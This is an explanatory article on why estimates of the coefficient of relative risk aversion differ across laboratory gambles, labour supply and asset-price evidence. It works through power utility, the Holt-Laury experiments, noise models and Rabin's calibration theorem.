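# Why estimates of relative risk aversion disagree across gambles, labour supply and asset prices

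## What the coefficient of relative risk aversion measures

Relative risk aversion measures how strongly a person avoids financial risk in proportion to what they have. Economists express it as one number, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, or γ (gamma). At γ = 0 a person cares only about the average payoff of a gamble. The higher γ is, the more of that average a person will give up to avoid the uncertainty.

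Economists need a value for γ to work out what people would pay for insurance, or how high a return stocks must offer for people to hold them. Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2022) note in *People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think* that almost every structural model (a model that derives behaviour from people's preferences) requires an assumption about it. Yet estimates of γ range from about 0.3 to nearly 50. Some of that spread comes from conflicting evidence, and some arises because economists use γ for several different things. The definitions show where these differ.

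### Utility and expected utility

A utility function, u(c), assigns a value to each level c of money, wealth or consumption, where consumption is what a person spends on goods and services over some period. Marginal utility, u′(c), is the slope of the function at c, or the value of one more dollar. It normally falls as c rises, so an extra $1,000 does more for someone living on $15,000 a year than for someone living on $150,000. A function whose slope falls in this way is concave.

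In 1738, Daniel Bernoulli used falling marginal utility to explain caution about gambles. Alaoui and Penta (2025), in *What's in a u?*, illustrate the idea with a choice between a sure $1 billion and a 50-50 chance of $2 billion or nothing. Both options average $1 billion, but the first billion matters far more than the second, so the sure billion is better. Even Rabin (2000), in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, grants that this probably explains much of people's aversion to very large financial risks.

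In expected utility theory, people rank gambles by the probability-weighted average of the utility of the outcomes, so a gamble with probability p of x and probability 1 − p of y has the value p·u(x) + (1 − p)·u(y). If u is a straight line, only the average payoff matters. If u is concave, a person loses more utility by ending up below the average than they gain by ending up the same distance above it, so they prefer to receive the average for certain. Risk aversion in this theory comes solely from the curvature of the utility function (Chetty 2006, *A Bound on Risk Aversion Using Labor Supply Elasticities*).

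### From curvature to γ

Curvature needs a careful measure, because utility has no natural unit. Multiply every utility by ten, or add five to each, and the ranking of gambles stays the same, while the second derivative u″(c), the rate at which the slope changes, grows tenfold under the multiplication. Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt solved the problem in the 1960s by dividing by the slope; Pratt's article of 1964 is now available in a reprint, Pratt (2013), *Risk aversion in the small and in the large*. The ratio −u″(c)/u′(c) is absolute risk aversion, the proportional fall in marginal utility per extra dollar. Multiplying it by c gives the relative measure:

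γ = −c·u″(c)/u′(c)

The coefficient of relative risk aversion is the percentage by which marginal utility falls when consumption rises by 1 percent. It has no unit, so, unlike absolute risk aversion, it is the same whether consumption is measured in dollars or yen.

Samartzis and Pittis (2022), in *Dynamic Estimates Of The Arrow-Pratt Absolute And Relative Risk Aversion Coefficients*, use two coin tosses to show why absolute and relative risk aversion are both useful measures. A person with $1,000 may refuse to toss a coin for $100 but, years later, with $100,000, accept the same toss without much thought. Absolute risk aversion describes that change. If the toss is instead for 10 percent of the person's wealth, the stake grows from $100 to $10,000, and relative risk aversion describes whether the person's attitude to the toss has changed.

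Both measures can be translated into the amount a person would pay to avoid a gamble. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount that a person finds exactly as good, and the risk premium is the gamble's average minus that amount. For a small, fair gamble, the premium as a share of wealth is roughly half of γ times the variance of the percentage gain or loss. The 10 percent toss has a variance of 0.01, so a person with γ = 1 would pay about half a percent of wealth to avoid it, and a person with γ = 2 about 1 percent. At γ = 48 the formula gives 24 percent, which can't be right because the toss can lose at most 10 percent. The approximation works only when γ and the risk are both modest. Larger values require an exact calculation, which uses the whole utility curve.

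### Power utility

Nearly all the estimates that follow use one family of curves, power utility:

u(c) = c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

The power utility function u(c) = c^(1−γ)/(1−γ) has marginal utility c^(−γ). Its coefficient of relative risk aversion is γ at every level of c, so it is also called constant relative risk aversion utility. The formula is undefined at γ = 1 because the denominator is zero. Subtracting the constant 1/(1−γ) does not change any choice, and the result approaches ln c as γ approaches 1, so economists treat γ = 1 as logarithmic utility.

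The family is appealing partly because it is convenient. Mehra (2003), in *The Equity Premium*, points out that it is scale invariant, so an economy can grow many times richer without any built-in drift in the returns investors require. Breunig and Freestone (2019) also provide some direct support. They tested whether the share of risky assets that Australian households hold fits a constant γ and, after allowing for measurement error, could not reject a constant γ.

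With power utility, γ measures how quickly marginal utility falls as consumption rises, even when there is no risk. If consumption doubles, marginal utility falls to 2^(−γ) of its former level. An extra dollar is then worth half as much as before at γ = 1, a quarter as much at γ = 2, about a thousandth as much at γ = 10, and about one part in 280 trillion at γ = 48. At γ = 48, even a 10 percent rise in consumption would cut the value of an extra dollar to about a hundredth of its former level.

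### A 50-50 chance of $50,000 or $100,000

In *The consumption of stockholders and nonstockholders*, Mankiw and Zeldes (1991) proposed a simple test of whether a value of γ is believable. Suppose a person's consumption will be either $50,000 or $100,000, with equal probability. What sure level of consumption, X, would the person find just as good? A person with γ = 0 would accept nothing less than the average, $75,000.

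At γ = 2 power utility is −1/c. The two outcomes have utilities of −0.00002 and −0.00001, which average −0.000015, and the sure amount with that utility is 1/0.000015, or about $66,700. At γ = 1 the same steps with logarithms give the square root of 50,000 × 100,000, about $70,700. The general formula is

X = [½·50,000^(1−γ) + ½·100,000^(1−γ)]^(1/(1−γ))

| γ | Marginal utility after consumption doubles (before = 1) | Sure amount as good as the gamble |
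|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $75,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | $72,900 |
| 1 | 0.50 | $70,700 |
| 2 | 0.25 | $66,700 |
| 10 | 0.001 | $54,000 |
| 48 | 0.0000000000000036 | $50,700 |

As γ rises, the $100,000 outcome matters less and X falls towards the worst outcome. Mankiw and Zeldes thought that sure amounts as low as $51,858, the figure for γ = 20, were already implausible. Their judgement rests on introspection, and readers can compare it with their own. The last two rows understate the case against very high values, though, because $54,000 and $50,700 look rather close together.

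A different gamble distinguishes γ = 10 from γ = 48. Suppose a person can choose between a sure $55,000 and a gamble that pays either $100,000 or $50,000. At γ = 10, the person takes the gamble if the probability of getting $50,000 is below about 42 percent. At γ = 48, that probability has to be below about 1.1 percent, so the person would choose the sure $55,000 over a 98 percent chance of $100,000 and a 2 percent chance of $50,000.

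### One number with three jobs

The arithmetic of the last example also applies without a coin toss. Suppose a person consumes $50,000 this year and $100,000 next year with certainty. Ignoring interest and impatience, total utility is u(50,000) + u(100,000), exactly twice the expected utility of the gamble. The steady yearly amount that is just as good is therefore again $70,700 at γ = 1 and $50,700 at γ = 48. At γ = 48, the person would give up about $48,500 of the $150,000 total to consume the same amount in both years.

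In power utility, γ sets how fast the value of extra money falls as a person gets richer, how much the person dislikes risk, and how much the person dislikes consumption that changes over time. Economists usually state the dislike of change through its inverse, the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures how readily people shift consumption between years when the interest rate changes. Power utility forces this elasticity to equal 1/γ. Mehra remarks that no fundamental economic reason requires this link, and it is easy to imagine someone who hates gambling but is content with a rising income. Epstein-Zin preferences, a utility model with separate parameters for risk and for shifts over time, remove the restriction.

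Estimates of γ can therefore come from very different data. Breunig and Freestone estimated it from how Australian households' consumption moves over time, and Chetty from how people adjust their hours when wages and unearned income change. Neither method uses choices between lotteries, yet both results are called the coefficient of relative risk aversion. Elminejad and colleagues left studies that use consumption data under power utility out of their literature survey because they found the meaning of those estimates too unclear.

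Whether the value of money and the dislike of risk really are one thing is an old dispute. Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage held in 1952 that u only summarises a person's choices among gambles and should not pass for a measure of satisfaction. Alaoui and Penta argue that even within expected utility u can have two layers. One is a function f for the value of money when nothing is at risk, which they define by trading money against some second good; the other is a transformation that captures attitude to "pure risk", with a constant α. For a level of money m, their result in terms of γ is

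γ of u = α·m·f′(m) + γ of f

Gambles and riskless trade-offs give the same γ if α is zero, but if α is positive, gambles give a higher γ that no study of riskless behaviour could recover. The decomposition needs a second good whose quantity doesn't affect attitudes to monetary gambles. This is an idealisation, though Alaoui and Penta suggest ways to approximate it.

### What c stands for

Even if everyone agreed on the theory, the size of γ would still depend on what the economist counts as c, because γ is absolute risk aversion multiplied by c. Meyer and Meyer (2005) show in *Relative Risk Aversion* that if two measures of c are related by Y = a + bX, then the same person's γ measured on X equals γ measured on Y times bX/Y.

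Suppose a person with $50,000 may win a prize of $100. Y is total wealth after the gamble, X is the prize, and the factor is 100/50,100, or about one five-hundredth. If the person's γ over wealth is 2, their γ over the prize is 0.004, which is almost indifference to risk. Conversely, a γ of 0.4 over the prize corresponds to about 200 over wealth. *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (Holt and Laury, 2002) defines utility over the prize alone, and its laboratory estimates centre on 0.3 to 0.5. To compare these estimates with one for wealth, an economist has to decide whether to assume asset integration, meaning that people judge a gamble by their total wealth after it.

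The value of γ also depends on whether it is measured over wealth or yearly consumption. Suppose a household spends $50,000 a year, made up of $40,000 that doesn't depend on its investments and 4 percent of a $250,000 portfolio. Only the $10,000 from the portfolio, a fifth of the total, varies with wealth, so γ over consumption is five times γ over wealth. Meyer and Meyer found a similar ratio in the published evidence, with γ somewhat above 1 for wealth that people can freely move between assets and roughly five times as high for consumption.

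Estimates of relative risk aversion (γ) can vary widely with the definition of wealth. Meyer and Meyer re-examined Irwin Friend and Marshall Blume's 1975 study of the portfolios of 2,100 American households. For households with wealth of $1,000 to $10,000, Friend and Blume's γ was 7.0 when wealth meant financial assets, 3.0 when it also included housing, and 2.7 when it included future earning power too. Some of this drop comes from households that move into a higher bracket as the definition widens. Among the richest households, the three figures were 3.1, 3.0 and 4.0. Meyer and Meyer's conversion to a common scale, which mainly removes the effect of taxes, changed them to 2.0, 2.0 and 2.4. For the poorest group, the highest converted estimate was still more than twice the lowest.

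The best-known estimates from three kinds of evidence stand as follows, each with its own c.

| Evidence | What c stands for | γ | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory gambles | The prize | 0.3 to 0.5 | Holt and Laury |
| Labour supply | Lifetime consumption | About 1, with a ceiling near 2 | Chetty |
| Stock returns with consumption data | Yearly consumption per person | About 48 | Mehra |

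## Estimates from gambles in the laboratory

The laboratory range of 0.3 to 0.5 comes from a sheet of ten choices between pairs of lotteries. Holt and Laury gave it to 212 people at three American universities, mostly students, and paid them according to their answers. An economist can calculate γ from those answers with little more than algebra, but the result depends on the size of the prizes and the kind of task.

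### A list of ten choices

Every row of the sheet offers a safe lottery, which pays $2.00 or $1.60, and a risky one, which pays $3.85 or $0.10. In row 1, the larger prize in each lottery has a 10 percent chance. That chance rises by 10 percentage points a row until row 10, where the choice is between a certain $2.00 and a certain $3.85. At the end, the experimenter picks one row at random and plays the lottery the person chose in that row.

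The risky lottery has the higher average payoff from row 5 onwards. Someone with γ = 0 therefore takes the safe lottery four times and then switches. A risk-averse person switches later, and the row where they switch shows how risk averse they are.

Take row 6, where the better prize has a 60 percent chance. Compared with the safe lottery, the risky one pays $1.85 more if the better prize comes up and $1.50 less if it doesn't. Weighted by their chances, the gain is worth $1.11 and the loss $0.60, so a person who cares only about averages takes the risky lottery. With power utility over the prize, the two sides come into balance at about γ = 0.41. The exponent 1 − γ is then 0.59, and the constant 1/(1−γ) cancels:

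Gain: 0.6 × (3.85^0.59 − 2.00^0.59) = 0.6 × (2.215 − 1.505) = 0.426

Loss: 0.4 × (1.60^0.59 − 0.10^0.59) = 0.4 × (1.320 − 0.257) = 0.425

Anyone with a γ above 0.41 should still choose the safe lottery in row 6. The same calculation for row 7 gives a threshold of 0.68, so a person who makes exactly six safe choices has a γ between 0.41 and 0.68. The table gives the intervals for the other switching points and the share of people in each interval, both at the original stakes and at stakes 20 times as high.

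| Safe choices | Interval for γ | Share at original stakes | Share at 20 times the stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | below −0.15 | 8% | 6% |
| 4 | −0.15 to 0.15 | 26% | 13% |
| 5 | 0.15 to 0.41 | 26% | 19% |
| 6 | 0.41 to 0.68 | 23% | 23% |
| 7 | 0.68 to 0.97 | 13% | 22% |
| 8 | 0.97 to 1.37 | 3% | 11% |
| 9 or 10 | above 1.37 | 1% | 6% |

In Holt and Laury's low-stakes gambles, two thirds of the subjects were risk averse even though no prize exceeded $4. Holt and Laury noted that other experiments had given estimates of relative risk aversion similar to theirs, such as 0.48 to 0.67 in auctions.

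The last row of the table matters for any comparison with the stock market, because a person with γ = 2 and a person with γ = 48 would both choose the safe lottery nine times and appear as "above 1.37". Holt and Laury labelled this group "stay in bed". The list separates people well for values of γ between about −1 and 1.4, but no pattern of answers could have produced an estimate near 48 for utility over the prize.

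### Larger stakes

Most participants filled in the list several times, first with the original prizes, then with much larger prizes that were hypothetical, real or both in turn, and finally with the original prizes again. Everyone offered the round with large real prizes agreed to give up their first-round winnings to enter it, a condition meant to keep those winnings from affecting their choices.

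| Stakes | Prizes of the risky lottery | Average safe choices, real money | Average safe choices, hypothetical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $3.85 or $0.10 | 5.2 | |
| 20 times | $77 or $2 | 6.0 | 4.9 |
| 50 times | $192.50 or $5 | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| 90 times | $346.50 or $9 | 7.2 | 5.3 |

If γ did not depend on the size of the prize, raising the stakes would leave the average choice unchanged, because multiplying every prize by k multiplies every utility by k^(1−γ) and so does not change which lottery a person prefers. With real money, however, people became steadily more cautious as the stakes rose. At 90 times the original stakes, the average choice implied a γ between 0.68 and 0.97, and 6 of the 18 people who faced those stakes avoided any chance of the $9 prize. In row 9, this meant turning down a 90 percent chance of $346.50 and giving up about $136 in average payoff.

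Only 19 people played at 50 times the original stakes and 18 at 90 times, because the sessions were expensive. The evidence at 20 times the stakes is much stronger. Of the 150 people who played for real money at that level, 84 made more safe choices than they had at the original stakes and 20 made fewer.

Raising the stakes had almost no effect on choices when the prizes were hypothetical. Of the 93 people who made both real and hypothetical choices at 20 times the original stakes, 44 were more cautious with real money and only 7 were less so. Holt and Laury concluded that people underestimate how much they will avoid risk when the money is real. That is a problem for surveys about large imaginary gambles, which are otherwise a cheap way to study stakes that no experimenter can afford.

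Winning a large prize made little difference to later choices. Of the 46 people who won $77, 21 made the same number of safe choices afterwards, 14 made fewer and 11 made more. People seem to have judged each gamble by its prizes rather than by the total wealth it would leave them with.

### The order of the tasks

Everyone in the original experiment faced the small prizes before the large real ones, so some of the extra caution might have come from having done the task before. Harrison, Johnson and colleagues (2005) raised this objection in a published comment and tested it with 178 people at the University of South Carolina. Of these, 123 filled in the list at the original stakes and then at 10 times those stakes, while the other 55 filled it in only at the higher stakes.

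Assuming a constant γ within each round, Harrison and colleagues estimated an average γ of 0.37 at the original stakes. At 10 times the stakes, the average was 0.74 for people who had already done the smaller version and 0.57 for those who had not. A little over half of the rise from 0.37 to 0.74 was therefore due to the stakes, and the rest was due to having done the smaller version first. They still agreed that risk aversion rises with the stakes.

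In their reply, Holt and Laury ran a new experiment with 216 students at the University of Virginia, most of whom saw only one version of the list. Those who played for the original prizes made 5.7 safe choices on average, and those who played for 20 times as much made 6.7. With hypothetical prizes, the averages were 5.6 and 5.7. Raising real stakes therefore increased the number of safe choices even in a design where order could not affect the result.

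The same data show how hard it is to measure the order effect. Students who saw the large real prizes after the small ones made 7.1 safe choices on average, 0.4 more than those who saw only the large ones. But the two groups who began with the small real prizes made 6.1 and 5.7 safe choices, also a difference of 0.4, although they had done nothing different up to that point. A gap of that size can easily arise by chance in groups of 48.

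### A utility function with rising relative risk aversion

The effect of stakes rules out constant γ, and the main alternative, constant absolute risk aversion, fits even worse. A person with an absolute risk aversion of 0.2 per dollar would make five safe choices at the original stakes, which is about right, but nine at 20 times those stakes, where the actual average was 6.0.

Holt and Laury needed a curve between these two. They used the power-expo function, which Atanu Saha had proposed in 1993:

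U(x) = [1 − exp(−a·x^(1−r))]/a

Its coefficient of relative risk aversion at a prize of x is

γ(x) = r + a(1−r)·x^(1−r)

If a is zero, γ equals r at every prize, as in power utility. If r is zero, absolute risk aversion is constant at a. When both are positive, relative risk aversion rises with the prize while absolute risk aversion falls.

The best fit to all the real-money choices was r = 0.269 and a = 0.029, which gives

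γ(x) = 0.269 + 0.0212·x^0.731

γ rises from 0.30 at a prize of $2 to 0.78 at $77 and about 1.8 at $346.50, as the second term grows from about 0.035 to 1.52. Over the same range, absolute risk aversion falls from 0.15 to 0.005 per dollar. A single curve with these two parameters, and a third for errors, closely fits the average choices for prizes from a few dollars to a few hundred.

This result closes part of the gap between the laboratory range and the larger values that economists find elsewhere. The fitted curve is best read as a summary of choices over prizes from $0.10 to $346.50, because the experiment contains no evidence about larger prizes. At a prize of $50,000, the formula gives a γ of about 58, and someone with that value would be more cautious than the investors in the equity premium calculation.

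### Errors in choosing

In the first round at the original stakes, 28 of the 212 people chose the risky lottery in one row and the safe one in a later row, a pattern that no single value of γ can produce. Crosetto and Filippin (2013), in *A Theoretical and Experimental Appraisal of Five Risk Elicitation Methods*, found the same behaviour in 17 percent of a sample in Jena, Germany. They also cite a study of 91 farmers in rural Senegal in which more than half switched back and forth.

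Economists deal with such errors by letting chance into the choice. Holt and Laury used a rule from the psychologist Duncan Luce, in which U_A and U_B are the expected utilities of the safe and risky lotteries:

Probability of choosing A = U_A^(1/μ) / [U_A^(1/μ) + U_B^(1/μ)]

The parameter μ measures the noise. As μ approaches zero, the person always takes the lottery with the higher expected utility, and as μ becomes very large, they choose each lottery close to half the time. If μ is 0.1 and the person is risk neutral (γ = 0), they pick the safe lottery about 8 percent of the time in row 6, where the average payoffs are $1.84 for the safe lottery and $2.35 for the risky one. In row 5, where the averages are closer, they pick it about 28 percent of the time. Holt and Laury estimated μ at 0.134.

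Without a term for noise, errors can look like risk aversion. A person who tossed a coin in every row would make five safe choices on average, and the table would classify them as slightly risk averse, with a γ between 0.15 and 0.41. Less frequent errors also pull the average towards five, which makes risk-neutral people look more cautious than they are and cautious people look less so. Someone with γ = 0 should make four safe choices. If they mark the wrong lottery in a random tenth of cases, they lose 0.4 of those four on average and gain 0.6 from the other six rows, which gives 4.2. With the same error rate, someone who should make seven safe choices averages 6.6.

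Guessing can't explain these results, even though the average of 5.2 safe choices at the original stakes is close to the five that coin-tossing would produce. Nearly everyone chose the safe lottery at the top of the list and the risky one at the bottom, and the average was 7.2 at the highest stakes. People may simply have been more attentive when more money was at stake, which is one reason Holt and Laury estimated noise and risk aversion together. When they left out the people who had switched back, the noise estimate fell to 0.110 and both parameters of the utility function rose slightly. The implied γ hardly changed, at about 0.33 for $2 and 1.7 for $346.50.

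A more common method adds a random error to the difference between the two expected utilities. This is the Fechner model, after the nineteenth-century psychologist Gustav Fechner. The probability of choosing the risky lottery is

Φ[(EU_risky − EU_safe)/σ]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the size of the typical error. Holzmeister and Stefan (2020), in *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited*, used it to estimate γ from four different tasks, and they describe a weakness that Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester had demonstrated in 2018. In this model a higher γ does not always mean a lower probability of taking the gamble.

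One of their tasks shows why. People chose between sure amounts and a gamble with equal chances of €15 and €5, and the estimated σ was 0.26. When the sure amount is €10 and γ = 1, its utility is 0.144 higher than the gamble's expected utility, and the model gives a 29 percent chance of taking the gamble. At γ = 2 the difference is only 0.033, because power utility flattens out at these amounts as γ rises, and the chance goes up to 45 percent. At γ = 5 it is practically 50 percent. A very risk-averse person would therefore choose almost at random, and an economist could not tell from such choices whether γ was near zero or very high.

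The remedy is to make γ itself random, so that it varies slightly from choice to choice. Holzmeister and Stefan kept the Fechner model for their main results because few people in their sample were extremely risk averse and they would have lost observations with the alternative. As a check, they also estimated the model with random γ, and the four tasks came out in the same order.

### Other tasks, other values

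An experimenter can also measure γ without a price list. In the bomb task there are 100 boxes, one of which contains a bomb. Each box a person collects adds a fixed sum, but if the bomb is among them they get nothing. Only the number of boxes, k, has to be chosen. With power utility, the expected utility is proportional to (100 − k)·k^(1−γ), which is highest when

γ = 1 − k/(100 − k)

A person who stops at 50 boxes is risk neutral, and a person who stops at 40 has a γ of one third. The highest γ the task can measure is just below 1, for a person who collects only one box. At γ = 1 or more, power utility assigns minus infinity to ending up with nothing. Every choice carries some chance of that outcome, and taking no boxes makes it certain, so the formula cannot rank the choices.

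Crosetto and Filippin ran the bomb task alongside the Holt-Laury list and three other tasks. In the lottery menu, people choose one of several 50-50 gambles, which range from a sure €4 to €12 or nothing. In the investment task, they divide €4 between a safe account and an asset that either returns 2.5 times the money or loses it. The balloon task pays for every pump, but the person loses everything if the balloon bursts. Each of the 444 participants did only one task, and the five groups gave much the same answers when asked directly how willing they were to take risks.

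Holzmeister and Stefan gave all four of their tasks to the same 198 people in Innsbruck, in random order. A risk-neutral person would earn about €12 on average in each task. The two sets of estimates follow, with Crosetto and Filippin's converted to γ from their own parameter, which equals 1 − γ.

| Task | Crosetto and Filippin: γ from the median choice | Holzmeister and Stefan: γ from the Fechner model |
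|---|---|---|
| Holt-Laury list | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Lottery menu | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| Bomb task | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| Sure amounts against one gamble | | 0.84 |
| Investment task | 0.25 | |
| Balloon task | −0.35 | |

The lottery menu gives one of the highest values in one study and the lowest in the other, while the bomb task's ranking changes in the opposite direction. Part of this disagreement comes from the statistical method. When Crosetto and Filippin fitted a model that allowed for errors in people's choices to their own data, the lottery menu gave 0.31 for men and 0.57 for women, instead of the 0.67 from the median choice. The balloon result is the least reliable because the stakes were half as large, some balloons burst before participants chose to stop, and participants had to work out the odds as they went along.

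Crosetto and Filippin (2016) used simulations to see how much estimates would differ across tasks because of features such as the number of options offered. These features accounted for part of the spread, but the differences in the real data were larger. Crosetto and Filippin suggest that some tasks, especially those that offer a sure amount, also pick up loss aversion.

Asking people to price a gamble can change the sign of γ. IZA World of Labor's *Measuring individual risk preferences* reports that a standard method, asking people for the lowest price at which they would sell a gamble, routinely yields risk-seeking estimates. People may name high prices out of habit, as they would at the start of a negotiation. Holt and Laury had used plain choices to avoid this bias.

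Still, leaving aside the balloon task and the selling prices, the averages in these experiments lie between about 0.25 and 0.85. The choice of task can easily double or triple an estimate at small stakes, but it does not bring the estimate near 10, let alone 48.

### The same people on several tasks

Estimates for individuals agree much less. In Holzmeister and Stefan's experiment, the rank correlations between the number of risky choices in one task and in another ranged from 0.22 to 0.37, so the most cautious person in one task was often near the middle in the next. Twenty-eight percent of participants appeared risk seeking in at least one task.

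Correlations between tasks can be misleading, because two tasks can rank people identically and still give each person different values of γ. Holzmeister and Stefan therefore also checked whether the intervals for γ overlapped. The four tasks form six pairs, and the average person's intervals overlapped in 2.8 of them, compared with 1.3 for simulated people who chose at random. When the simulation instead drew each person's four choices independently from the whole group's real answers, the results were much like the experiment's, which suggests that a person's choice in one task did little to predict their choice in another.

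Pedroni, Frey and colleagues (2017), in *The risk elicitation puzzle*, reached a similar result with 1,507 people and six tasks. The share of risk seekers ran from zero in the balloon task to 79 percent in a card game, and rank correlations between tasks ranged from 0.06 to 0.34. Only 13 percent of participants fell on the same side of risk neutrality in all six tasks, compared with the 9 percent expected if answers were shuffled at random between people. Pedroni and colleagues concluded that people may construct their risk preferences when asked for them.

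A less drastic explanation for the low correlations is that people's results vary even when they repeat the same task. In an earlier experiment, Crosetto and Filippin asked people to do the bomb task five times, and the average correlation between rounds was only about 0.35. Its correlation with a different task could hardly be higher, even if both measured exactly the same trait. Dulleck (2019), in *Within-Subject Intra- and Inter-Method Consistency of Two Experimental Risk Attitude Elicitation Methods*, reports the same pattern for the Holt-Laury list. People who filled it in twice gave consistent answers as a group, but far from consistent answers individually.

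Noise probably explains much of the disagreement between tasks, but not all of it. Pedroni and colleagues corrected for measurement error and found much the same inconsistency. Random mistakes also cannot easily explain why whole groups are more cautious in one task than in another.

Holzmeister and Stefan have some evidence that people understand how much risk they are taking. Immediately after each task, participants rated the riskiness of their decision from 1 to 7. The tasks with the highest estimated γ were the ones where people thought they had taken the least risk. Scores on a test of numerical skill were unrelated to consistency. Holzmeister and Stefan argue that it would be odd to call such choices mistakes. The ratings show that people could recognise a cautious choice after making it, but the layout of the task could still have shifted their preferences.

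VoxEU's *Risk attitudes are context specific* recommends that researchers who need a value of γ for one person use a task that resembles the decision under study, and preferably at least two different tasks. Based on the evidence from Innsbruck, a second task would often give a different interval for γ for the same person.

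## Small stakes, large stakes and the role of existing wealth

In textbook expected utility theory, utility depends on total wealth. Under that assumption, the laboratory choices give values of γ hundreds or thousands of times larger than if utility depends on the prize alone.

### From prizes to wealth

In row 6 of the Holt-Laury list, a person who can't decide between the two lotteries has a γ of 0.41 over the prize. Suppose this person has $50,000 and judges each lottery by the wealth it would leave. The possible results run from $50,000.10 to $50,003.85. Absolute risk aversion, a, hardly changes over such a narrow range, so the utility of a prize x is close to −e^(−ax) and the existing $50,000 drops out of the comparison. The lotteries are equally good when

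0.6 × (e^(−2.00a) − e^(−3.85a)) = 0.4 × (e^(−0.10a) − e^(−1.60a))

Both sides come to about 0.14 when a is 0.30 per dollar. Multiplying by wealth gives γ = 0.30 × 50,000, or about 15,000.

Someone with $50,000 and a γ of 2 over total wealth has an absolute risk aversion of 0.00004 per dollar. They would pay less than a hundredth of a cent to avoid the risk in row 5, where the risky lottery pays 17.5 cents more on average. They would therefore switch to the risky lottery in the same row as a risk-neutral person, but two thirds of Holt and Laury's participants switched later.

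Raising the stakes increases γ over the prize but lowers γ over wealth. With prizes 90 times as large, a person who is indifferent in row 7 has a γ of 0.68 over the prize and an absolute risk aversion of 0.0057 per dollar. With wealth of $50,000, this implies a γ over wealth of about 290, compared with 15,000 for a person who is indifferent in row 6 at the original stakes.

The standard example is an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, which many people would turn down. Someone indifferent to this bet has an absolute risk aversion of about 0.0009 per dollar, which implies a relative risk aversion (γ) of 45 at a wealth of $50,000 and about 270 at $300,000. With γ = 2 and a wealth of $50,000, a person would take the bet if the possible gain exceeded $100.40.

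Arrow had shown that a person with a smooth utility function will always accept a small enough share of a favourable bet. Economists understood this as a result about tiny stakes, but Rabin showed that "small" can mean hundreds or thousands of dollars.

### Rabin's calibration argument

These conversions assume a particular utility curve, but Rabin showed that no concave curve over total wealth can explain both caution about $100 and sensible behaviour about $100,000 if the caution about small bets holds at every level of wealth. His theorem's only assumptions about the curve are that utility rises with wealth and that marginal utility never rises.

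Suppose someone with wealth W turns down an even chance of losing $10 or gaining $11. The $11 above W is then worth no more to them than the $10 below W, so on average each of those 11 dollars is worth at most 10/11 as much as each of those 10.

Suppose the same person would also turn down the bet if they were $11 richer. The next $11 must then be worth at most 10/11 as much per dollar as the $10 below them. Those $10 are the upper part of the first block of $11, and because marginal utility falls, they are worth no more per dollar than the whole block. So the cap on the second block is 10/11 × 10/11, or about 0.83. Each further $11 at which the person would still refuse the bet multiplies the cap by 10/11. At $220 above W, a dollar is worth at most 3/20 as much as a dollar just below W, and at $880 above W it is worth at most 1/2,000 as much.

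The caps shrink so fast that they add up to a finite total. Set the average value of the $11 just below W at 1 per dollar. Then all the money above W, however much there is, is worth at most

11 × [10/11 + (10/11)² + (10/11)³ + …] = 110

Below W, the same reasoning runs in reverse, and each block of $11 is worth at least a tenth more per dollar than the one above it. The first eight blocks, a loss of $88, come to

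11 × (1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1⁷) = 126

A loss of $88 therefore outweighs any possible gain. Rabin's table of even-odds bets includes the same result for a loss of $100, along with many others.

| A person who always turns down | must also turn down |
|---|---|
| lose $10 or gain $11 | lose $100 or gain any sum |
| lose $100 or gain $101 | lose $10,000 or gain any sum |
| lose $100 or gain $105 | lose $2,000 or gain any sum |
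| lose $100 or gain $110 | lose $1,000 or gain any sum |
| lose $1,000 or gain $1,050 | lose $20,000 or gain any sum |
| lose $1,000 or gain $1,250 | lose $6,000 or gain any sum |
| lose $10,000 or gain $12,500 | lose $60,000 or gain any sum |

Rabin's theorem assumes that the person turns down the small bet at every level of wealth. Gelman (2005) points out that the theorem therefore assumes a good deal about preferences, though little about the utility curve. Rabin also worked out cases in which the person turns down the small bet only below a certain level of wealth. Above that level, marginal utility need not fall any further.

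| Turns down | while wealth is below | so at wealth of | also turns down |
|---|---|---|---|
| lose $100 or gain $105 | $350,000 | $340,000 | lose $4,000 or gain $635,670 |
| lose $100 or gain $125 | $100,000 | $90,000 | lose $600 or gain $36 billion |
| lose $1,000 or gain $1,050 | $500,000 | $400,000 | lose $40,000 or gain $6,356,700 |

The same steps explain the last row. The range from $400,000 to $500,000 contains about 95 steps of $1,050, and each one divides the cap by 1.05, so a dollar at $500,000 is worth less than 1 percent of a dollar at $400,000. Measured in dollars at the person's present level, the first $100,000 of gains is worth at most $21,000 and the remaining $6.26 million at most about $61,000. Together they are worth less than the $40,000 loss, which is equivalent to losing at least $113,000.

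Earlier writers had come close to this result. Bengt Hansson showed in 1988 that someone with constant absolute risk aversion who is indifferent between a sure $7 and an even chance of $21 or nothing would prefer the $7 to a 38 percent chance of any sum, however large. In 1963, Paul Samuelson discussed a colleague who declined an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $200 but would take 100 such bets. Samuelson proved that an expected-utility maximiser who would decline the single bet at a wide enough range of wealth levels must decline the series too. Yet the series pays $5,000 on average and has a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing any money.

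Samuelson thought his colleague was making a mistake about small probabilities. Rabin blamed the theory, because the utility curve that would justify the first refusal is absurd. If absolute risk aversion is constant, a dollar becomes about 1.62 times as valuable with every $100 lost, so after a loss of $10,000 it would be worth 800 billion billion times as much as before. At a wealth of $50,000, the colleague's relative risk aversion, γ, would be about 240.

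### Utility of income

Rabin's chain of caps requires a single utility curve that stays fixed as the person gets richer. Cox and Sadiraj, in *Small- and Large-Stakes Risk Aversion*, object that the axioms of expected utility theory apply whatever the prizes are. The prizes can be either levels of total wealth or amounts of income, meaning gains and losses from the person's current wealth. Auction theorists normally use utility of income.

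One example is a curve that gives utility y^0.9 to an income y of at least $1 and 0.9y + 0.1 to anything less, with losses counted as negative income. Someone with this curve wants a gain of at least $149 to risk $100 at even odds, so they turn down an even-odds bet to lose $100 or gain $110 whatever their wealth. But they will risk $1,680 for a gain of $3,412 at the same odds. If utility depended on total wealth instead, a person who turned down the $110 bet at every level of wealth would never risk $1,680 at even odds, however large the possible gain.

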